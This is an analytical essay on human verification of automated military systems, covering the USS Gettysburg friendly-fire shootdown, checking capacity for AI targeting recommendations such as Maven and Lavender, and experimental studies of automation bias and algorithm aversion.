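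Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the carrier's strike group, the ships and aircraft that operate with the carrier. Its crew could use three systems to recognise friendly aircraft. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends out a coded signal, and transponders on friendly aircraft reply; Mode 5 is the current encrypted version. Link 16 is a radio network over which each aircraft reports its own position and identity. The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) reports that all three systems had known problems when the ship deployed.

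Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, reconstructs the evening from the Navy's report. Gettysburg lost Link 16 at 18.15, two minutes before the carrier launched a strike on Houthi forces in Yemen. Air Force Times reports that the link was down until just after 21.00. The Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. By 21.51 all the strike aircraft had landed. Observers on Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft was back, but defending fighters and refuelling aircraft were still in the air.

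Then a helicopter came in to land on the cruiser. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had to reduce its main radar's coverage for the landing until shortly before it fired. An E-2D radar plane overhead might have filled the gap, but its radar was having problems. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch also took over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs the ship in combat, while the jets were returning.

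At 23.23 Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks tagged "unknown", which the team took for cruise missiles. The captain decided to fire in self-defence. The first missile launched about a minute later, and the second about 40 seconds after that. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

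### Who knew, and why the crew trusted the display

Every question on the list would have given a warning that night. The details come from Shukla and TWZ.

| Question | Sign | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and links | Five IFF failures and resets in the last five hours; repeated losses of Link 16 | The people who reset the IFF; not the strike group or the new watch |
| Operating conditions | Reduced radar coverage | The crew members handling the helicopter landing |
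| Output | Two "unknown" tracks near a carrier that was still recovering aircraft | The watch team, which thought the recovery was over |
| Independent source | The first jet had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers | The carrier |
| Rate | About 11 IFF faults a day in the previous week | Anyone who read the watch officer's logbook |

The last row shows how a fault can look normal when the baseline fault rate is too high. At 11 faults a day, a five-hour period would contain 2.3 on average, and one such period in twelve would contain five or more by chance, so five faults that evening were not unusual. But the equipment's specification allowed no such faults, so the first one of the week was a warning. The strike group's standing orders required working IFF on every US ship, and nobody reported the five failures up the chain of command.

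Air Force Times reports that investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The faults made that belief easy to hold because they were intermittent, so each reset could look like a repair. According to TWZ, old IFF replies sometimes stayed on the screen, and at other times Mode 5 replies failed to appear or the system did not match them to the CEC tracks. An operator who sees no reply beside a track can't tell an enemy missile from a friendly jet whose reply was lost.

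A missing IFF reply is strong evidence that a track is hostile only when the equipment works. Suppose, for illustration, that eight of every ten tracks approaching a carrier at landing time are friendly aircraft and two are missiles. If the IFF shows replies from 99% of friendly aircraft, a track with no reply is a missile 96% of the time. If faults lose 40% of the replies, that figure drops to 38%. A watch team that doesn't know about the faults will still treat a track with no reply as almost certainly a missile.

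Besides leaving a gap, the reduced radar coverage may have made the crew lose a correct identification of the jet along with its track. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that an operator did get a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter operation. When the radar picked up the jet again, he writes, someone identified it as a hostile missile. His account relies on unnamed sources and appeared months before the Navy published its report.

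The command-and-decision component of Aegis, the cruiser's combat system, handles Mode 5 replies, Link 16 identity messages and electronic-warfare reports, which identify an aircraft by its radar emissions. Eyer also claims that software faults in this component held up all three kinds of message, which would mean they were not independent checks. Suppose each kind goes missing one time in ten. All three would go missing together one time in a thousand if the causes were independent, but one time in ten if they shared a single cause. A Navy officer later confirmed to reporters that an IFF software problem affected other ships too, but the rest of Eyer's claim still depends on his sources.

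### Equipment and people

Public accounts disagree about how much the equipment mattered. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up insistently when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. It mentions no technical fault. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed, but also lists malfunctions of the IFF and the E-2D's radar among the causes.

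That claim is hard to accept. The investigation, as quoted by TWZ, lists the "deficient condition" of the IFF and a Link 16 identification problem among the circumstances. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. *Machine Failing* recounts that the Navy had also blamed the crew first after the USS *John S. McCain* collision, before later investigations pointed to the ship's software.

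There is still a strong case against the people involved. The report found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The report called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The finding that the admiral should have stopped the second launch seems harsher, since he had only about 40 seconds after the first.

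Some of the human errors began well before that night. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. For the strike, the cruiser's crew had a couple of printed slides that left out the plan for the defending fighters. A watch team that doesn't know when its own aircraft are due back can't judge whether an unknown track is plausible.

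The radar reduction was neither a machine fault nor a human error, but a normal procedure that happened at a bad moment. For the other failures, it makes little sense to ask what share of the blame lies with machines, because either working IFF or a better-informed watch team might have prevented the launches. Eyer writes that Gettysburg's missile system will not fire at a target that has given a valid Mode 5 reply, so working IFF would probably have blocked both launches. A watch team that knew the IFF was faulty might have called the carrier before firing, and the carrier was already talking to the first jet. Fixing the software took months, but the new watch could have been told in one sentence at the handover that the IFF had failed five times in five hours, so a missing reply told them very little.

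## How much checking the available time allows

Opening a source record, calling another unit or searching the raw video takes minutes. When software produces recommendations faster than people can check them, some go unchecked, and the unit can either choose which ones to check or leave that to chance.

### Sixty recommendations an hour

Suppose a targeting cell receives 60 recommendations an hour and 10% of them are wrong, so six errors arrive each hour. A full check takes one analyst six minutes and catches 80% of errors. Three analysts can do 30 full checks an hour, enough for half the recommendations. The cell acts on every recommendation that nobody rejects.

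If the analysts choose at random, their half contains three errors. They catch 2.4 of these and miss 0.6. The three errors in the other half also pass, so 3.6 errors an hour get through. The analysts do better if they can identify a riskier half that contains 80% of the errors. They could also give every recommendation a three-minute check, which in this example catches half the errors.

| Method | Errors in what they check | Caught | Errors that pass |
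|---|---|---|---|
| Full checks of a random half | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Full checks of the riskier half | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Three-minute checks of everything | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

This ranking depends on how well the analysts can guess where the errors are and how much a short check catches. If the half they check fully contains a share *s* of the errors, 6 × (1 − 0.8*s*) errors pass. If short checks catch a share *q*, 6 × (1 − *q*) pass. Fully checking the riskier half is therefore better than short checks whenever 0.8*s* is greater than *q*. If short checks catch 50% of the errors, the riskier half has to contain more than 62.5% of them for full checks to be better. Short checks are better than full checks of a randomly chosen half if they catch more than 40% of the errors.

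A unit has to measure *q* separately for each kind of error. Three minutes may be enough to catch a mislabelled truck. But if only a new satellite image can reveal that a record is outdated, and fetching that image is the last step of the full check, a check that stops halfway will miss every outdated record.

Checks also reject some correct recommendations. If hurried analysts reject 10% of the correct ones, the cell loses 5.4 of them an hour when it briefly checks everything. If full checks reject 5%, it loses about one an hour. This difference in losses could matter more than the difference between 3.0 and 3.6 errors, depending on what the cell is recommending.

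### Why queues grow

A unit with enough checkers on paper can still have long delays. Suppose one checker can do ten items an hour on average. If items arrive at random and the length of a check varies a good deal, the average time to clear an item, including the wait, is 1/(10 − arrivals per hour) hours:

| Arrivals per hour | Average time to clear an item |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes |
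| 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 2 hours |

The time rises so steeply because a checker can't use idle minutes to check items that haven't arrived yet, so a burst of items after a quiet spell still creates a backlog. At five arrivals an hour, the checker can handle five more, so a backlog of five takes about an hour to clear. At nine arrivals an hour, the checker can handle only one more, and the same backlog takes about five hours. If every check took exactly six minutes, rather than six on average, the average time at nine arrivals an hour would fall from an hour to 33 minutes.

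The queue keeps growing if more than ten items arrive an hour. In the targeting cell, 30 more recommendations come in each hour than the analysts can check. If the cell held each one until an analyst had checked it, 120 would be waiting after four hours, and the next to arrive would wait another four. A mobile missile launcher would probably have moved by then. Checking items in order of arrival works poorly in an overloaded cell, because the analysts spend their time on the oldest information.

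People under pressure tend to shorten their checks, so the queue may seem under control while they catch a smaller share of errors. A supervisor can spot the shorter checks from the totals. If three analysts clear 50 items in an hour, they spent an average of 3.6 minutes on each, even if the procedure requires six.

### What makes an output hard to check

Verification complexity is the work it takes to find out whether an output is right. It varies widely between outputs that look equally simple on a screen.

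| Output | What a check needs | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| "Truck at this spot" | The video frame | Seconds |
| "This building is a naval facility" | A recent image and the date of the last observation | Minutes to hours |
| "This man commands the cell" | The original intercepts, perhaps with an interpreter | Hours to days |
| "No civilians in the building" | Long observation from several sides | Hours, and still uncertain |

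An analyst can check a claim quickly when the evidence is next to it and one look can settle it, but the check takes a long time if the analyst has to repeat the original analysis. Claims that something is absent are especially hard to check, since ten minutes of video without civilians doesn't show that a building is empty.

People may also be more likely to skip checks that are hard. In *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2016), a review of 40 studies, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people followed wrong automated advice even when they had only one task, typically when the advice was hard to verify. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed such errors on the strain of multitasking. Few of the 40 studies tested the effect statistically against a control group, so the link to difficult verification is plausible but not firmly established. In *What is Human in Judgment?*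 (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the review's further finding that people made more of these errors with an aid that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Designers can make some checks quicker. If the targeting cell's software put the latest image, its date and the source report beside each recommendation, a full check might take four minutes instead of six. The three analysts could then check 45 recommendations an hour, and even with random selection only 2.4 errors would pass. That is nearly as good as choosing the riskier half, and the analysts would not have to guess where the errors are. They would still need access to the full record, because the software may have left out a report that contradicts its recommendation.

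### How fast Maven works

Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, which quotes the same study, the ultimate goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each one. A much smaller team has fewer people who might notice a mistake, although many of the 2,000 were surely not checking anything.

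The figures from the 2026 campaign against Iran should not be compared directly, because one counts targets struck, another targets processed and a third targets generated. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. According to GZERO Media (2026), Katrina Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* cites a claim by US Central Command that it was generating 1,000 targets an hour.

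Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, gave Congress the official account in May in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026). He credited Maven and a related data platform with enabling strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks. He said they had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but on the next page he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen "from weeks to hours". The two figures may describe different stages, since software can assemble a file in seconds while headquarters take hours to agree on it. Stanley did not say how long anyone spent checking a target.

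That missing figure matters more than the number of strikes. At six minutes each, checking 1,000 targets takes 100 hours, which 13 analysts could do in one eight-hour shift. If a proper check of a building takes two hours, the same list would need 250 analysts for that shift. So carrying out 1,000 strikes in a day doesn't by itself prove that the checks were superficial, especially if staff had examined many of the sites before the war.

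Having people review intelligence at every stage does not ensure that any of them has time to open the evidence. Manson reports that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up. Defenders of the current process point out that people remain involved throughout. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* says analysts verify intelligence, legal teams review it and commanders decide. Admiral Brad Cooper, quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's *Beyond Targeting* (2026), said that humans would always make the final decisions, while AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds.

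Witnesses told Congress much the same on 16 September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the article, adds the question of whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a real choice. An analyst with enough time and information still can't prevent a bad strike without the authority to hold it.

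The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held the hearing that day. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups and research institutions and nobody from the Pentagon, so their warning is more an informed argument than a measurement. Congress seems to have little data, since NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* found that even the leaders of House defence committees did not know how the military was using AI against Iran.

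### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The best-known claim about checking time concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024, the magazine +972 quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Responsible Statecraft later gave a shorter time, attributing to the magazine "a few seconds of rubber-stamping".

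The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, also call the claim that operators had only seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept.

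If the officer's account is right, one person could approve 180 targets an hour, and the check could not catch a man Lavender had wrongly marked. Both accounts may be partly true, with reviewers spending 20 seconds at one stage and longer before some strikes. Records of how long each reviewer had each file open would settle this, but the army has not published any.

Checking is at least as important under the explanation Kahn and colleagues prefer. Suppose Lavender marks 100 people at a strict confidence threshold, 10% of them wrongly, and 200 people at a looser one, 20% of them wrongly. The number of wrongly marked people rises from 10 to 40, and checking each person on the list for six minutes takes 20 hours instead of 10. If a commander loosens the threshold without adding checkers, there are more errors and each one is less likely to be caught.

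### Choosing what to check

Confidence scores are the obvious way to choose how much checking each identification needs. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) gives an example in which high confidence could be enough for immediate action, medium confidence could require human review, and low confidence would require more intelligence. She wants armed forces and their allies to agree on the thresholds, because otherwise one team may fire on a recommendation while another with the same video feed waits for a review.

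Common thresholds would help allies understand each other, but the scheme fails when the confidence scores are unreliable. The US Air Force's experimental targeting model gave high confidence scores to its wrong answers too, so nearly all its errors would have been acted on without a check. In the targeting cell, if a change of terrain made the model overconfident and the checked half contained only 30% of the errors, 4.6 errors would get through each hour, more than if the checked half had been chosen at random.

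Ranking recommendations by harm and reversibility is safer because it doesn't depend on the model's own confidence scores. Suppose ten of the 60 recommendations are strikes on buildings and the other 50 are suggestions to move a drone's camera. A wrongly pointed camera wastes a few minutes, and the crew can point it back. If the analysts choose which recommendations to check at random, 0.6 mistaken strikes pass each hour. If two analysts separately check every strike, and their errors are independent, only 0.04 pass. That leaves ten checks for the camera suggestions, so 4.2 of those errors get through. The total number of errors rises from 3.6 to 4.2, but the cell is much less dangerous, so a unit shouldn't judge its checking by the total.

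Analysts should still check a few randomly chosen items from the low-priority pile. In the original example, the half that nobody checks has an error rate of 4%. If the analysts use three of their 30 checks each hour there, they will find about one error in a ten-hour shift, on average. They would find four or more by chance in only about 3% of shifts, so that many errors would suggest that the rule for choosing what to check has stopped working. These random checks leave three fewer checks an hour for the riskier items.

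### Making room for more checks

Staff can check fixed sites before an operation starts. Fifty analysts working eight-hour days could spend two hours checking each of 1,000 buildings in five days. Some of that work goes to sites that nobody ever attacks, and the results go out of date. The school in Minab had been on a target list for years, so a unit also needs a short final check for anything that has changed since the two-hour check.

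Testing the software beforehand is a weaker substitute. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current evaluations reveal little about how people and AI behave together under time pressure and in a military hierarchy. A unit can partly fill this gap by rehearsing at the expected pace. If staff plant 50 errors among the recommendations and the analysts catch 30, the unit should plan for a catch rate of about 60% rather than 80%.

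Limiting the rate of recommendations reduces errors the most. If the cell accepts only 24 an hour and checks them all, with three analysts working from a shared queue, each one takes about 12 minutes on average to clear, and 0.5 errors pass. But the cell also gives up about 32 correct recommendations an hour. How much this matters depends on how many the force can act on. If its aircraft can attack only ten targets an hour, most of the extra recommendations would not have led to an attack. The limit works best if people can choose which 24 to take, since a simple cut-off may discard the urgent ones.

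Six analysts could in theory check all 60 recommendations, but they would be at full load and the queue would keep growing. With seven, the average item takes about ten minutes and 1.2 errors pass, but working around the clock in three shifts would require 12 more trained analysts. Sharing one queue reduces delays without adding staff. When three checkers each receive nine items an hour in separate queues, an item takes an hour on average. If they all draw from one queue, the average falls to about 22 minutes, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a backlog.

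A second AI can examine every recommendation within seconds and flag some for the analysts to check first. Suppose it flags 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct recommendations, or nine items an hour. If the analysts check those nine and then a random 21 of the rest, about 2.3 errors pass. If the second model makes most of the same mistakes as the first and flags only 20% of the errors, 3.4 pass, which is hardly better than having no second model. If the analysts also start treating this model's unflagged items as safe and check only the flagged ones, five of the six errors pass, which is worse than having no second model. The safest arrangement is to let the second AI add items to the analysts' list but never remove any.

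### When waiting costs lives

Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants legal limits on autonomous weapons, accepts that people can't sort through all the data a modern command receives, and that a force which observes and decides faster than its enemy has an advantage. But it argues that the same speed and volume make human oversight fail.

Suppose a mortar is killing one soldier every five minutes, and software has located it. The chance that the location is wrong is 10%, and a strike in the wrong place would kill ten civilians. A six-minute check that catches 80% of errors would save 0.8 civilian lives on average, but 1.2 soldiers would die during the check. A two-minute check that catches half of errors would save 0.5 civilian lives, and 0.4 soldiers would die. The two-minute check therefore results in fewer deaths on average than either the six-minute check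 or no check.

For a fixed building, the full check is usually much the better choice. Commanders will rarely have such precise numbers, and they may not accept a calculation that treats soldiers and civilians alike. Asking what will happen during the next six minutes is still a better guide than a general order to move fast.

A force can sometimes gain time by risking equipment instead of people. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the analyst Larry Lewis's proposal to use "tactical patience", in which an uncrewed vehicle moves closer to find out whether a threat is real. If it is, the force may lose the vehicle. This works for a drone watching a suspicious truck, but not for a ship facing an incoming missile.

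### Missile defence

Suppose a radar detects a missile 24 kilometres away, flying at 800 metres per second. It will hit in 30 seconds. The system needs five seconds to confirm the track. The interceptor needs 12 seconds to reach the missile and should do so at least five seconds before the missile would hit. That leaves eight seconds for the decision. If three missiles arrive together, the crew has the same eight seconds for all of them.

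Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defence. Five seconds is long enough for an operator to stop an attack that already looks wrong, but too short to obtain the new evidence a real check needs. Even the disputed figure of 20 seconds per Lavender target is four times the proposed minimum.

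The safeguards therefore have to be in place before the missile appears. Since the Patriot accidents of 2003, the US Army has tried to do this by limiting the use of automatic firing mode. According to Brookings, Patriot crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where a person decides whether to fire. They may use either mode against ballistic missiles and missiles that home in on radars, and they typically use automatic mode.

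This rule relies on the classification being right. In 2003 the Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Both classifications would still allow automatic fire today. Manual approval was not much protection either, because the operator who fired on the F/A-18 approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

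Limits on automatic fire are more reliable when they don't depend on the label. A crew can block automatic fire in the corridors that friendly aircraft use to return to base, or allow it only while the IFF is passing its tests. Each limit can also prevent automatic fire at a real threat, such as a missile coming down one of those corridors.

Crews also need to review the operating mode when the threat changes, and they have hours for that. The Patriot batteries went to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks. In the first 30 days they faced nine, while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been about friendly aircraft. A commander could have seen from the daily flight schedule that the balance between missiles and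 friendly aircraft was shifting, and moved the batteries to a more cautious mode.

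## Relying on the system too much or too little, and what training changes

The Patriot operator who fired on the US Navy F/A-18 in 2003 could have refused, but he followed the system's recommendation without examining it. Psychologists call this automation bias. It includes errors of commission, in which the operator acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the machine did not report it. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's correct advice, is called algorithm aversion.

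| What the detector does | Analyst goes along with it | Analyst overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marks a tank | Right | Algorithm aversion |
| Marks a bus as a tank | Error of commission | Right |
| Leaves a tank unmarked | Error of omission | Right |

Correcting one of these errors can make another worse. If a commander tells analysts to be more suspicious of the boxes on their screens, they will probably reject more of the correct boxes too, and they will still have no particular reason to search the rest of the image. The right level of trust also varies with conditions. An analyst who identifies 80% of vehicles correctly should usually defer to software that identifies 95%, but not if snow cuts the software's rate to 60%.

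### Why people miss rare failures

*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes how a system's good performance can lead an operator to check it less. Each correct recommendation raises trust, so the operator checks a little less, and when nothing bad happens, it becomes easier to check even less next time. A failure reverses the process, but good software may go a long time without one. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong and an operator handles 20 a day, about half of all weeks will pass without an error. These long gaps between errors may be why Lyell and Coiera found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids.

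People also monitor a machine poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. A drone analyst who also answers the radio and writes the log is in this position. The review found the problem in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

Whether an aid recommends an action or only gives information may also matter. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Accurate aids helped, but pilots with an inaccurate aid did worse than pilots with none, even though the aircraft's motion contradicted the advice. Inaccurate aids did more harm when they recommended an action than when they only reported where the ice was. A study of command-and-control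 decisions found a similar pattern. But in their own experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues found automation bias whether the aid only diagnosed a fault or also planned and carried out the repair, so it would be premature to assume that an aid is safe because it only gives information.

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, takes up an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because unreliable systems keep people alert. Whether this is true depends on how much the error rate falls and how many more of the remaining errors the operator misses. Suppose 5% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and an alert operator catches 80% of the errors, so ten pass. With better software, only 0.5% are wrong and a relaxed operator catches 20% of those, so only four pass even though the operator is much worse at catching errors. In this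 example, software with less than a fifth of the original error rate would be safer even if nobody checked it.

The argument is stronger when conditions change. If new terrain raises the error rate of both systems to 30%, the alert operator misses 60 errors and the relaxed one misses 240. A reliable system is therefore most dangerous just after it becomes unreliable, which a distribution shift can cause without any warning on the screen.

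### West Point cadets and civilians

Most of this evidence comes from civilians. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all of whom were no older than 25 and had attended university.

Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which some of the aircraft's features were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at it. They answered, received a recommendation in most rounds from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

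The main comparison covers the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful participant could verify the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Kahn and colleagues count cadets as rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of their trials and civilians in 45.1%.

These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI's advice was right and nobody could make an error of commission, because the totals of 516 and 1,592 match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, according to the researchers' statistical model.

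The 45% figure is probably a poor measure of aversion because it seems to include people who had already given the correct answer and kept it. If 100 people receive correct advice and 77 of them keep the correct answer they had already given, those 77 count as rejecting the advice, even if the other 23 all accept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine. The finding that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms is therefore weak.

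### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes working with AI, makes cadets better at using AI advice, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. People weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and the two surveys were three years apart, with ChatGPT released in between. The cadets were 72% male, compared with 43% of the civilians. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, which earned them a small amount of course credit, so those who did may have been unusually willing to take part.

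The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. People who are guessing lose nothing on average by taking someone else's guess, so some of the civilians' apparent automation bias may be a reasonable response to not knowing the answer.

The estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% are adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and AI background, and the gap remains. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. Someone who is right 77% of the time will score three or fewer out of five in about one attempt in three, so the adjustment may leave part of the difference in skill uncorrected. The evidence for the gap is also weaker than it appears in the simplest test, which treats every trial as separate although each person contributed about two. Once the model allows for this,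 a gap this large would arise by chance about once in ninety times.

Within the model, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice, which is harder to reconcile with the training explanation. If lessons about AI protected the cadets, AI background should probably have shown some effect. Selection, motivation or a general military habit of careful identification could explain the gap just as well. The academy could learn more by testing the same cadets on arrival and again later, or by giving the AI lessons first to a randomly chosen half of a class.

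The experiment also differs from an operations room in two ways. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a detector usually labels the image before the operator has judged it, which probably makes the operator more likely to accept the label. And the advice was right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two possible answers. Reluctance to switch was ideal in the experiment, but it would lead to avoidable errors with software that is right 95% of the time.

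The cadets did take the adviser's testing into account, a habit that would help with a real system. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. Civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something the adviser had failed to report.

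### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a larger study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The researchers scored each person's AI background, based on knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% among people with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most.

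Horowitz and Kahn see a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their reading, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and the most knowledgeable rely on it about as much as they should. The switching rates alone don't establish this, because they include switches to both right and wrong answers. The most knowledgeable people also switched less often (16%) than the beginners (20%), so it seems odd to interpret the beginners' rate as aversion and the experts' rate as good judgement.

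The quality of the switches is better evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of these switches that corrected a mistake, instead of creating one, rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Knowing more about AI may help people recognise good advice, although the people who knew more may simply have looked more carefully at the aircraft. If the curve is right, an hour's introduction to AI could leave soldiers more inclined to follow its advice than no introduction would. Units should test for this effect instead of assuming that any instruction helps.

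### When the crew overrules correct data

Kahn and colleagues use the USS *Vincennes* as their example of algorithm aversion. They write that in 1988 the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as an airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own wrong judgement.

Ding's account, in which the display did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, fits that description less well, because people who misread a display have not rejected its advice. The *Vincennes* crew may well have needed remedies for both problems. A crew that distrusts correct data needs practice in which the machine is right and the crew's expectation is wrong, whereas one that can't read the data quickly needs an arrow beside the altitude.

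The crew of the *Gettysburg*, another Aegis cruiser, made the opposite error 36 years later when they relied on identification equipment that had been failing all evening. An order to trust Aegis more might have saved the airliner but would have made matters worse on the *Gettysburg*, so crews need to know which outputs they can trust on a given day.

### Practising with a machine that fails

Researchers in Berlin tested whether people can learn this from experience. They had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault, and the students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs. They also had routine side tasks, such as recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

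*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a test with 24 students, one of whom was excluded. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half of them also saw it fail during training, when it failed to report two of ten faults and the experimenter gave each student feedback on which faults they had noticed. The other half practised with an aid that never failed.

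In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18.2% of those who had practised with missed alarms. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22.2% and 18.2%, so the first group seems to have learned about as much from one real miss as the second had from practice.

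Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms had made students watch for missed alarms but had not made them check diagnoses. The same researchers had earlier found that students who practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing.

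Reichenbach and colleagues followed in 2010 with a study of 88 students, all of whom had practised finding faults by hand and heard the same advice to cross-check. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the final wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail (4.5%). Students who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4% of the relevant readings, compared with 92.0% in the other group, but did not take significantly longer to check.

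In the same experiment, among students who had not seen a failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and only three of 22 did so after twenty. With such small groups the difference could easily be chance, but it gives little support to the idea that trust grows more dangerous with every success. If students had checked less and less as correct diagnoses accumulated, one would expect more of them to follow the wrong one after twenty.

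Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them apparently did not take in what they saw. Access logs are therefore of limited use to supervisors, because a record that an analyst opened a satellite image doesn't show that the analyst noticed the football pitch in it.

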